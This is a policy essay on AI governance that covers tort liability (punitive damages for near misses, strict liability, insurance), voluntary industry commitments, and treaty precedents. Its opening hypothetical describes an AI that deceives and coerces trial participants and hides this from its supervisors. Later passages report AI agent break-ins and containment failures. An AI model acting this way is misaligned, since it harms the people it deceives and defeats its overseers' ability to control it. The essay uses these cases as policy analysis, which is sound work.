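Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, its developer should pay for the catastrophe it risked. He imagines a system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky, because a system that would do this might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

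Ordinary damages would cover only the participants' injuries. Weil would add punitive damages, which American courts can award on top of compensation. He writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that the aim is to "pull forward" the liability that no court could enforce after a catastrophe.

In the example above, the developer's expected payment falls $900 million short of the expected harm. If near misses occur with a probability of 2 percent, the award that closes the gap is

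$900 million ÷ 0.02 = $45 billion per case.

All the victims of one near miss would share this sum. The calculation follows what the law review article *Deterrence and Damages* calls the "multiplier principle". If a wrongdoer has a one-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty should be four times the harm.

The prospect of this award makes the six-month delay worthwhile for the developer. Halving the risk of catastrophe halves the correct award to $22.5 billion, and the developer saves $500 million in expected payments for a delay that costs $200 million. If the delay instead halved only the number of near misses, perhaps by fixing small failures without reducing the underlying danger, the correct award would double to $90 billion and the developer would save nothing on punitive damages.

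In Weil's published example, which is less extreme, a hundred trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. Weil divides the $2 billion among the plaintiffs but does not adjust for the chance that no near miss would have happened. If that kind of near miss had a probability of 2 percent, the developer would have expected to pay $40 million for a $2 billion risk. Full deterrence would require a total award of $100 billion.

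Punitive damages also work only if near misses are common enough. The developer in the first example cannot pay more than $100 billion, so if the probability of a near miss were below 0.9 percent, no award it could pay would close the gap. Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that ten per catastrophe would probably be too few. He suggests that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses turn out to be rare. They could be rare for the most worrying kind of system, one that behaves well until it can do great damage.

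### What a jury would have to estimate

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If a jury estimates CT as of the release, it allows for the chance that nobody would be hurt, which raises the award. But Weil also suggests that the jury could add up the harm the system actually did. That would leave out the adjustment, as his clinical trial example does.

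The last two terms measure how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average for all compensable harms. A customer who lost money because a chatbot misquoted a refund policy would therefore get little or nothing extra.

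N is the hardest to estimate. Weil suggests that expert evaluators list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the probability that the model is able to do it and the probability that it would do it if able. The total would be a minimum, since they may have missed some ways. They would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when training or releasing the model, without raising their estimate because of the later accident.

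The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard this would be. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could document its own losses fairly easily. But the jury would also have to decide how likely these agents or similar ones had seemed to cause a catastrophe before the test began. If one expert said 0.1 percent and another said 0.001 percent, their recommended awards would differ by a factor of 100.

### What American law allows

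American courts could not award such sums today. They generally require proof of malice or recklessness before a jury can award punitive damages. Plaintiffs could rarely prove either against a developer that tested its model in the usual way and misjudged the result.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In a 2003 case, the Supreme Court said punitive damages are more likely to be lawful if they are less than ten times the compensation. The clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. A $45 billion award would stay within a ratio of nine to one only if the near miss itself had done at least $5 billion of damage.

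Courts have sometimes allowed much higher ratios. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, a ratio of more than 500 to one. TXO had used a worthless deed to try to win back oil and gas royalties, and the main opinion took account of the millions of dollars potentially at stake. The case supports Weil's argument because it lets a court consider harm that did not happen. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the potential loss was the plaintiff's own.

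The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation for deceit and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Jurors may consider the risk to the public when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was, but the "potential harm" they compare with the award is harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the harm in Weil's N would fall on people outside the lawsuit. Lawyers using his approach could argue that the ruling does not cover a near miss, which has not injured those people. But the Court also objected that jurors would have to speculate about the number of victims and their injuries, and that objection would apply with even more force.

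Some scholars think the courts have misunderstood what punitive damages are for. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, tie them to the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, a rationale that does not require malice. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, argues that the focus on proportion obscures a second purpose, which is to make companies bear the cost of widespread harm. Judges have had decades to adopt such ideas, and Weil himself does not expect them to do so for AI. He would rather legislatures changed the rules. A statute could remove the malice requirement and give developers fair notice of what they might owe, but the Supreme Court would still decide whether the awards were constitutional.

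### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Besides punitive damages, Weil wants strict liability for training and deploying powerful systems that their developers do not understand, on the same grounds that it applies to blasting. Courts could make this change themselves, though he thinks they probably won't.

He objects that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got round its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Product liability would help less than its name suggests, because a victim who blames a model's design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented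 the harm.

Shavell found, however, that negligence gives a stronger incentive to a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do, because taking proper care frees it from liability altogether. Suppose a $60 million safeguard would halve the risk in the first example. Under strict liability, the developer would not buy the safeguard, because it would save only $50 million in expected payments. Under negligence, if a court would treat leaving it out as negligent, buying it would save the whole $100 million. Negligence therefore works better for precautions that courts already recognise. Strict liability works better for precautions that nobody has invented yet, so Weil's case for it is strongest if AI safety depends mostly on those.

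LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for only some AI harms. It would strengthen the rules for AI agents and cyber risks, and might ease them for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for businesses could hurt the people it should protect by making insurance against injury more expensive. A narrow rule partly answers this concern, because the added cost matters less if the rule covers only a few very dangerous activities.

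Compulsory insurance, the third part, increases what a developer stands to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. A policy covering $500,000 would cost $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. But the policy encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, insurance may make the customer less careful.

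Under Weil's version, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to have that much insurance coverage. The developer could not deploy the model unless it found an affordable policy or showed that it had enough capital of its own. This would restrain a company whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk and so do not fear a future lawsuit, because they would have to convince an insurer before deployment. The insurer would need access to the company's internal information, much as an auditor does.

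Weil estimated in 2024 that the largest available insurance policies covered about $10 billion. A policy that large would matter most for small developers. In the example, the expected cost to a developer worth $1 billion would rise from $1 million to about $11 million, while the cost to the $100 billion developer would rise only from $100 million to $110 million, so insurance cannot replace punitive damages for the richest companies.

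### Officials who oppose immunity

Weil has not changed his position. Harvard (2026) announced a talk in February at which he would argue for all three measures. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since also backed the idea that developers should answer for harm.

On September 15, Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He urged both houses of Congress not to exempt the companies. He repeated the point to CNBC the following week, according to Fortune's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident and said of the developers, "They can slow down any time they want to."

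*Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that a growing number of current and former federal officials are telling lawmakers not to let AI companies decide how government regulates them. Sina's *特朗普拟以法律责任约束AI行业，失控模型谁担责成焦点* (2026) reports that by October the administration was looking to legal liability as its way of making AI safe, but that there was still disagreement over whether the developer or the business using the model should pay.

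Bessent told the committee that the companies were asking for a liability exemption, but the record is more mixed. FedScoop notes that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, but that Amodei, in his September essay, asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver would let rivals discuss safety and would not stop a victim from suing. Bessent's position would rule out a federal version of Ball's plan, which would protect certified developers from some lawsuits.

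Opposing an exemption is also a much smaller step than Weil's proposal. It leaves developers under existing law, mostly negligence, without making them pay extra for a near miss. In the CNBC interview, Bessent imagined companies that admitted a 10 percent chance of an "extinction-level event" and then asked the government to relieve them of liability. He was right that this would be outrageous, but lawsuits would be impossible after an extinction because nobody would be left to bring them.

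### Would the courts act too late?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate, partly because courts change the law slowly while AI develops fast. Weil, who replied to them in 2024, agrees that lawsuits alone may be too slow, and therefore wants legislatures to set the rules before the first big case. The prospect of paying would then be enough to influence developers, and in the best outcome none would ever have to pay punitive damages. An insurance requirement would start to cost developers money as soon as they deployed a dangerous model.

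Liability works well for harm from models already on sale, but less well for capability warnings, most of which come before anyone is hurt. Nobody could have claimed damages over the tests that showed what Claude Mythos Preview could do, or over METR's forecast. Liability might still have encouraged Anthropic to hold the model back, but it would have given the government no way to require this. An insurance requirement that began at public release would also have come too late for the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, which happened while OpenAI was using or testing its agents internally.

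### Can juries price a remote catastrophe?

Weil has two replies to people who doubt that jurors can estimate a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The first is that regulators face the same problem, because they need some estimate of the risk to decide how strict a rule should be. They also have to decide before anything has gone wrong, while a jury knows how one system failed. The second is that juries do not need to be accurate every time. If some awards are too high and others too low, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount on average.

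The second reply is weaker when awards approach a company's whole wealth. Suppose one jury in ten would award $450 billion and the other nine would award nothing. The average award is $45 billion, as the first example requires. But the developer can pay only $100 billion, so it pays $10 billion on average. Large jury errors therefore leave developers with too little reason to be careful, even if jurors are not biased.

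A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed multiplying damages according to how many danger signs from a set list are present in a case. Weil finds this formula arbitrary because it gives every sign the same weight and many of them are matters of degree. But he would welcome a better one, which a legislature could write into law. Until researchers can estimate these risks more reliably, the choice is between a formula that gets every award somewhat wrong and juries whose awards may differ by a factor of 100.

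### Developers beyond the reach of the courts

National liability rules could also push developers abroad, or put domestic ones at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that don't face the same costs. Weil replies that a foreign company is still liable if it injures people in a country with strict rules. That works if the company has offices, bank accounts or income from customers there that a court can seize. A Chinese developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, and owns nothing in the United States, could ignore an American judgment.

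Weil would start with treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments, although he concedes that such a treaty between the United States and China may not be feasible. Relying on liability would therefore still require diplomacy in the hardest cases, though a treaty on judgments would require less of states than a limit on training.

Liability would not cover some harm even if a court had power over every company. If one developer published research that helped its rivals catch up, and another then rushed out an unsafe model, the victims could sue only the second developer. Governments are even harder to deter, because sovereign immunity generally protects them from lawsuits. If a state took over its leading AI company, Weil expects the officials in charge to respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

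## The case for voluntary commitments and waiting

Treaties, audits and liability rules require lawmakers or diplomats to write binding text while AI is changing quickly. Some people think they should wait until they know what to regulate. In the meantime, developers would make public promises, and the government would learn about their models by working with them.

The Trump administration is this position's most powerful supporter. On September 29, 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The White House had earlier said it was not overseeing AI models because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", the law firm King & Spalding reports. Michael Kratsios, director of the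 White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally.

### Why wait?

Definitions in AI law go out of date quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer in late 2026 could match a model that just met the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would not have to report it. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a broader version of this point in September, saying that technological progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Had Congress turned that report into a statute,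 the statute would still be in force. This is a good argument against writing a fixed number into law, but a weaker one against a duty to report break-ins, which need not mention training.

Rules can also favour companies that are already large. A $1 million audit takes 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 10 percent for one earning $10 million. Legislators have partly dealt with this by exempting smaller firms from some requirements, as California did with its heavier duties. The behaviour of large companies is mixed evidence that they benefit from regulation. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules, which fits the theory. But Chatham House, a research institute in London, points out that developers have commercial reasons to resist transparency and verification, and industry pressure helped remove the audit requirement from New York's law.

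President Trump's main argument is about China. He describes AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place", and says, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). MIRI's own estimate that the American lead was about six months in 2025 supports part of this reasoning, because a six-month delay imposed only on American developers would erase that lead, although rules that take little time to follow do not carry the same risk.

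Some company leaders deny that safety requires going slower. "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after meeting Trump. He expects companies to develop safety technology alongside more capable models. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe, a halt would also delay safety research.

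Developers have also held models back without a law requiring it. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, and in late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman told CNBC the next day that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". These decisions show that managers will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence of what the same managers would do if a rival were about to overtake them.

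The last argument is that protecting the targets is the best defence against misuse. If one developer's model is restricted, criminals can switch to a similar one from another developer, but they can't use any model to exploit a software flaw that has been repaired. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 follows this reasoning by setting up a voluntary partnership in which the government, developers and operators of critical infrastructure find and fix vulnerabilities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It also prioritises prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

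This approach works well for software if owners install the repairs. A better-protected portal might have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Australian Medicare data. The approach works less well for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a software update. It also offers little protection against a model that its own developer can no longer control.

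### The White House agreement of September 2026

The main instrument of the voluntary approach is the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it at the White House on September 29, 2026, along with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI.

Under the agreement, each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. Free Press Journal's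 *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes these terms.

Including training matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any public release. The Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out that stage.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the agreement names no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), "almost like a constitution". According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem, but safety advocates reply that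 those laws apply only after the damage is done.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. American consumer protection law generally forbids companies to deceive the public, so a developer that advertised its compliance with a voluntary agreement while ignoring it might face a claim. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

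The agreement's main advantage is speed. A White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3 it agreed dates with the six companies. By December 31 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review. The Illinois audit duty begins a year after these auditors are due to start.

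But the companies hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check, and they write those standards themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the agreement needs rules for auditors too, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. The writer has a commercial interest in such rules, but a company that must choose an auditor within weeks, with no outside standard to meet, has a reason to pick an undemanding one. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

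The internal teams may also lack influence. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Under this agreement, no one outside a company can make its managers listen to the internal team.

### Early government access to new models

The June order also gives officials a way to examine models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, they must develop a classified process for testing models' cybersecurity capabilities and set the capability level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and may help choose those partners. Morrison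 Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) adds that the government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

Officials had until August 1 to design this framework, and one has since said it is final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI agreed to take part within days of the signing.

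This design avoids the problem of outdated definitions fairly well, because the threshold depends on what a model can do and officials can move it without asking Congress. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is sensible, and it covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or greatly speed up AI research, would not qualify on those grounds.

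The order also rules out mandatory licensing and gives officials no authority to block a launch, even if they find something alarming, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Within weeks the administration was delaying American models by other means, so the lack of a statute did not spare companies from restrictions.

### Could states agree even if they wanted to?

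People often confuse the case for waiting with the claim that binding international rules would be good but states cannot agree on them. If China offered to accept inspected limits on training, someone who thinks agreement is desirable but impossible would welcome the offer, but Trump probably would not. When he discussed cooperation with China in September, he said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

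Chatham House makes the second claim, calling binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from letting other states constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments believe the winner of the AI race may gain a lasting strategic advantage. Smaller countries depend on one of the two for chips and models, and many would rather secure access than insist on strict rules.

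International bodies are too weak to overcome this. Most cannot enforce anything against a great power, and the UN works by consensus, which tends to produce whatever its least willing member will accept. Regulators are also far poorer than the companies. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, or more than €1 billion a day. Governments therefore rely on developers for much of their evidence, and Chatham House thinks states that can't agree on the evidence will not agree on limits.

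Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held that July, also describes the United States and China as moving apart. But in September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Chatham House considers this kind of narrow coordination possible, and MIRI's staged path to a treaty includes a similar step. Chatham House also described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers, but that view is hard to defend after so many leaders raised AI at the United Nations in 2026.

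American officials who say a treaty is impossible are partly describing their own government's opposition, which a later president could reverse. The argument also applies only to agreements between states, so even if it is entirely right, Congress could still require audits or change liability rules.

Chatham House does not recommend doing nothing, either. It expects that a crisis could make agreement possible, as the Chernobyl disaster did for international nuclear safety rules and the 2008 financial crisis did for stronger bank capital requirements. But it warns that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance", and that the results depend heavily on preparation. MIRI gives a similar reason for drafting its treaty now.

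### Building capacity before writing rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) think governments can prepare before settling the rules. Under their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", democratic governments would avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they need to respond to very different futures (LawAI, 2026).

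Their argument has four assumptions:

- AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage the risks.
- A technology this important to national security will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait for the systems to arrive.

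The last assumption matters most for the timing, and the shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois offers some support for it. Experts a government hired now would be useful whichever rules it later chose.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and containment failures at Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold said governments needed mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, a better view of how companies use models internally, and a clear plan for responding. A duty to report is itself a binding rule, so LawAI's restraint is mainly about limits on what developers may build, and much less about what they must tell the government.

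A LawAI working paper, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggests how legislators could commit to such limits without imposing them yet. Its two authors, one of whom favours significant regulation and the other a more hands-off approach, propose that a rule should take effect only once AI can cheaply check whether companies are complying. In their example, a ban on exporting models with certain risky abilities would begin after the commerce secretary found that an automated system could identify the models covered by the ban. The system would have to miss no more than 1 percent of covered models, wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of others, and cost no more than $10,000 per check. The cost limit would keep the rule from becoming what they call an "unintentional moat for larger firms".

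Even such an accurate system would leave work for people. If 10 models out of 1,000 were covered, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 more, so about half of its warnings would be false. The authors want it to produce a summary for human review. They also admit that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the finding that puts the rule into effect. A harder problem is that a dangerous ability may appear before a reliable test for it. The authors expect that models too weak to automate compliance will generally be less dangerous, but Mythos Preview was already finding serious software flaws while evaluators could not certify any model as safe.

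LawAI concedes to people who want to wait that early rules can do harm and that nobody yet knows enough to write lasting limits. It also accepts two points made by supporters of treaties and audits, that voluntary promises are not enough and that governments must start before the danger is obvious.

Supporters of a halt would still object that a treaty becomes harder to enforce as chips spread while governments prepare. A government might hire excellent staff, give them every legal power they asked for, and then find that it could no longer enforce the limit it wanted. If governments want to keep the option of limiting training, they also need to start tracking large stocks of chips, even if they never use that option.

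## How quickly treaty text can be agreed, and whether its definitions last

MIRI, LawAI and Chatham House all want preparation before a crisis, and Chernobyl is the usual example of how fast states can move after one. The Soviet reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. By September 26, states had adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping a country that has had one. The drafters took much of their wording from earlier guidelines, but still had to negotiate the most divisive question.

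### What the Chernobyl drafters started from

The IAEA's governing board asked for the two agreements on May 21, 1986, less than four weeks after the explosion. It told the drafters to take account of two sets of guidelines the agency had already published, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). Work on these had begun in 1982, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the agency to rethink how it handled emergencies.

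The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) were written so that two governments could adopt them on the spot in an emergency or use them as a model for longer-term agreements. Under the guidelines, overall control of the assistance "should rest with the requesting State". The 1986 convention gives that state the same role but replaces "should" with "shall".

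The convention on warnings draws even more on earlier guidelines. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), a state should report an accident if radioactive material might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the convention uses the same phrase. The convention's list of what to report (including the facility, the time, the nature of the release and the weather) also follows the guidelines closely. The IAEA's record of the negotiation also contains a working draft of each agreement.

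Experts from 62 countries finished both texts between July 21 and August 15, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They settled the question of accidents with nuclear weapons only on the last day. Until the day before, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons. The compromise was a new article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. Italy still refused to join the consensus on scope, with its expert objecting that a government had to report an accident only if, in its own judgment, the release would both cross a border and matter for safety on the other side.

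In September the full conference turned down proposals for a stricter duty. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) quotes Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, calling the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

The guidelines alone had changed little. The Soviet Union had helped write them, yet it took nearly three days to disclose the accident. Asked what difference the convention would have made, Blix answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". But the head of the Soviet delegation said officials had not realised that contamination would leave the country. Under the convention's test, a government that believes contamination will stay within its borders has no obligation to report the accident.

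About three years of preparation therefore came before the five months. American and Soviet experts took part, so both governments already knew the basic wording. Governments have done no such preparation for MIRI's text. A less encouraging precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how a UN commission debated until 1949 where inspectors could go and what they could measure. The Soviet Union then became the second nuclear power, and the commission stopped working.

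### Which warnings led to treaties

Other agreements took much longer.

| Agreement | Counting from | Time to an agreed text | Further time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months | 1 month |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada's invitation to negotiate, October 1996 | 14 months, to signing | 15 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | 28 months | 15 months |
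| Physical protection of nuclear material | Call by a review conference, 1975 | About 4 years | More than 7 years |

The last of these is the most useful comparison with Chernobyl, because the IAEA was again in charge and could again work from existing text, its 1972 recommendations on guarding nuclear material against theft. Watanabe records in *Multilateral conventions* that states adopted a convention on the subject in 1979 and that it entered into force only in February 1987. No disaster had pushed governments to hurry. Existing guidelines seem to make a fast treaty possible, but governments also need a reason to want one.

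Three Mile Island produced no treaty. The accident released little radiation and harmed nobody abroad, and American regulators could correct the failures it exposed without help from other countries. Its international effect came later, through the guidelines.

The ozone treaty took longer to agree than its reputation suggests. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy ozone, and manufacturers resisted controls for about a decade. States had signed a framework convention before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985. By then some chemical companies expected to sell substitutes.

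No single event prompted the Mine Ban Treaty. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997, and 122 did. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Their absence made agreement easier, but it also contributed to later withdrawals. In 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving.

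Where a warning did lead to an agreement, five conditions keep appearing:

- A body with technical staff and the standing to convene rival governments already existed.
- Everyone could see what had caused the harm.
- The harm crossed borders.
- The main governments' interests pointed roughly the same way.
- A workable remedy was ready.

Covid-19 met only some of them. Governments disputed how the virus had emerged and competed for vaccines. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to write a pandemic treaty. They adopted one in May 2025 without the United States, but had still not settled how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens.

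These conditions are more useful as a checklist for preparation than as a forecast. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, and half a dozen cases cover only a few of them. The cases are also famous, and the people who chose them knew how they ended. Warnings that governments ignored leave less of a record, so nobody knows how many met all five conditions. Some well-known cases also fit the conditions poorly. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, states agreed only on a voluntary action plan, even though the accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl and the IAEA was larger and more experienced by then. The landmine negotiators succeeded despite opposition from the most powerful military states.

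The obligations a treaty places on governments probably matter as much. The Chernobyl convention on warnings required them to make a telephone call and provide some data. The nearest AI equivalent is a duty to report incidents such as the Medicare breach. Governments could plausibly agree on such a duty in five months, but a cap on training is more like the arms treaties that took years.

### How one word stopped the talks in Geneva

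Negotiators on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, had already discussed the subject for years and had a draft when they met in Geneva in November 2026. They met at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The conference can act only if all the parties agree.

The United States and Russia had already weakened the experts' draft in September. Their diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting it, the Washington Post reported. They removed requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that a person verify targets before a strike, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes.

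Many governments still hoped for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Fifty of them, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The United States preferred to leave controls to individual states.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. On Friday afternoon, the text on the screen was a proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood. The majority then retreated to a "protocol", and later to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions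 allowing it to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that states can now spend until 2028 developing an instrument that may not bind anyone. They did not lack preparation. A draft can save time only once the governments able to block it want a result, and in Geneva the long drafting stage gave those governments more chances to remove text.

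### What voting and entry-into-force clauses would change

More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough even if all 128 parties had voted, and the conference would probably have opened negotiations on the first day it tried. The landmine negotiators used a two-thirds rule when they negotiated outside the same Geneva convention, whose members had agreed in 1996 to restrict mines but not to ban them.

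Russia could still have declined to ratify a text adopted by vote. Voting lets willing states make rules for themselves, but how much that helps depends on the rule. Each country that destroys its landmines makes some people safer, whatever Russia does, but a cap on AI training would work only if the United States and China took part.

Supporters of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests got around one veto, but the treaty's terms created another. India blocked the text in a negotiating body that worked by consensus, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Several of them, including the United States, China and India, never have, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

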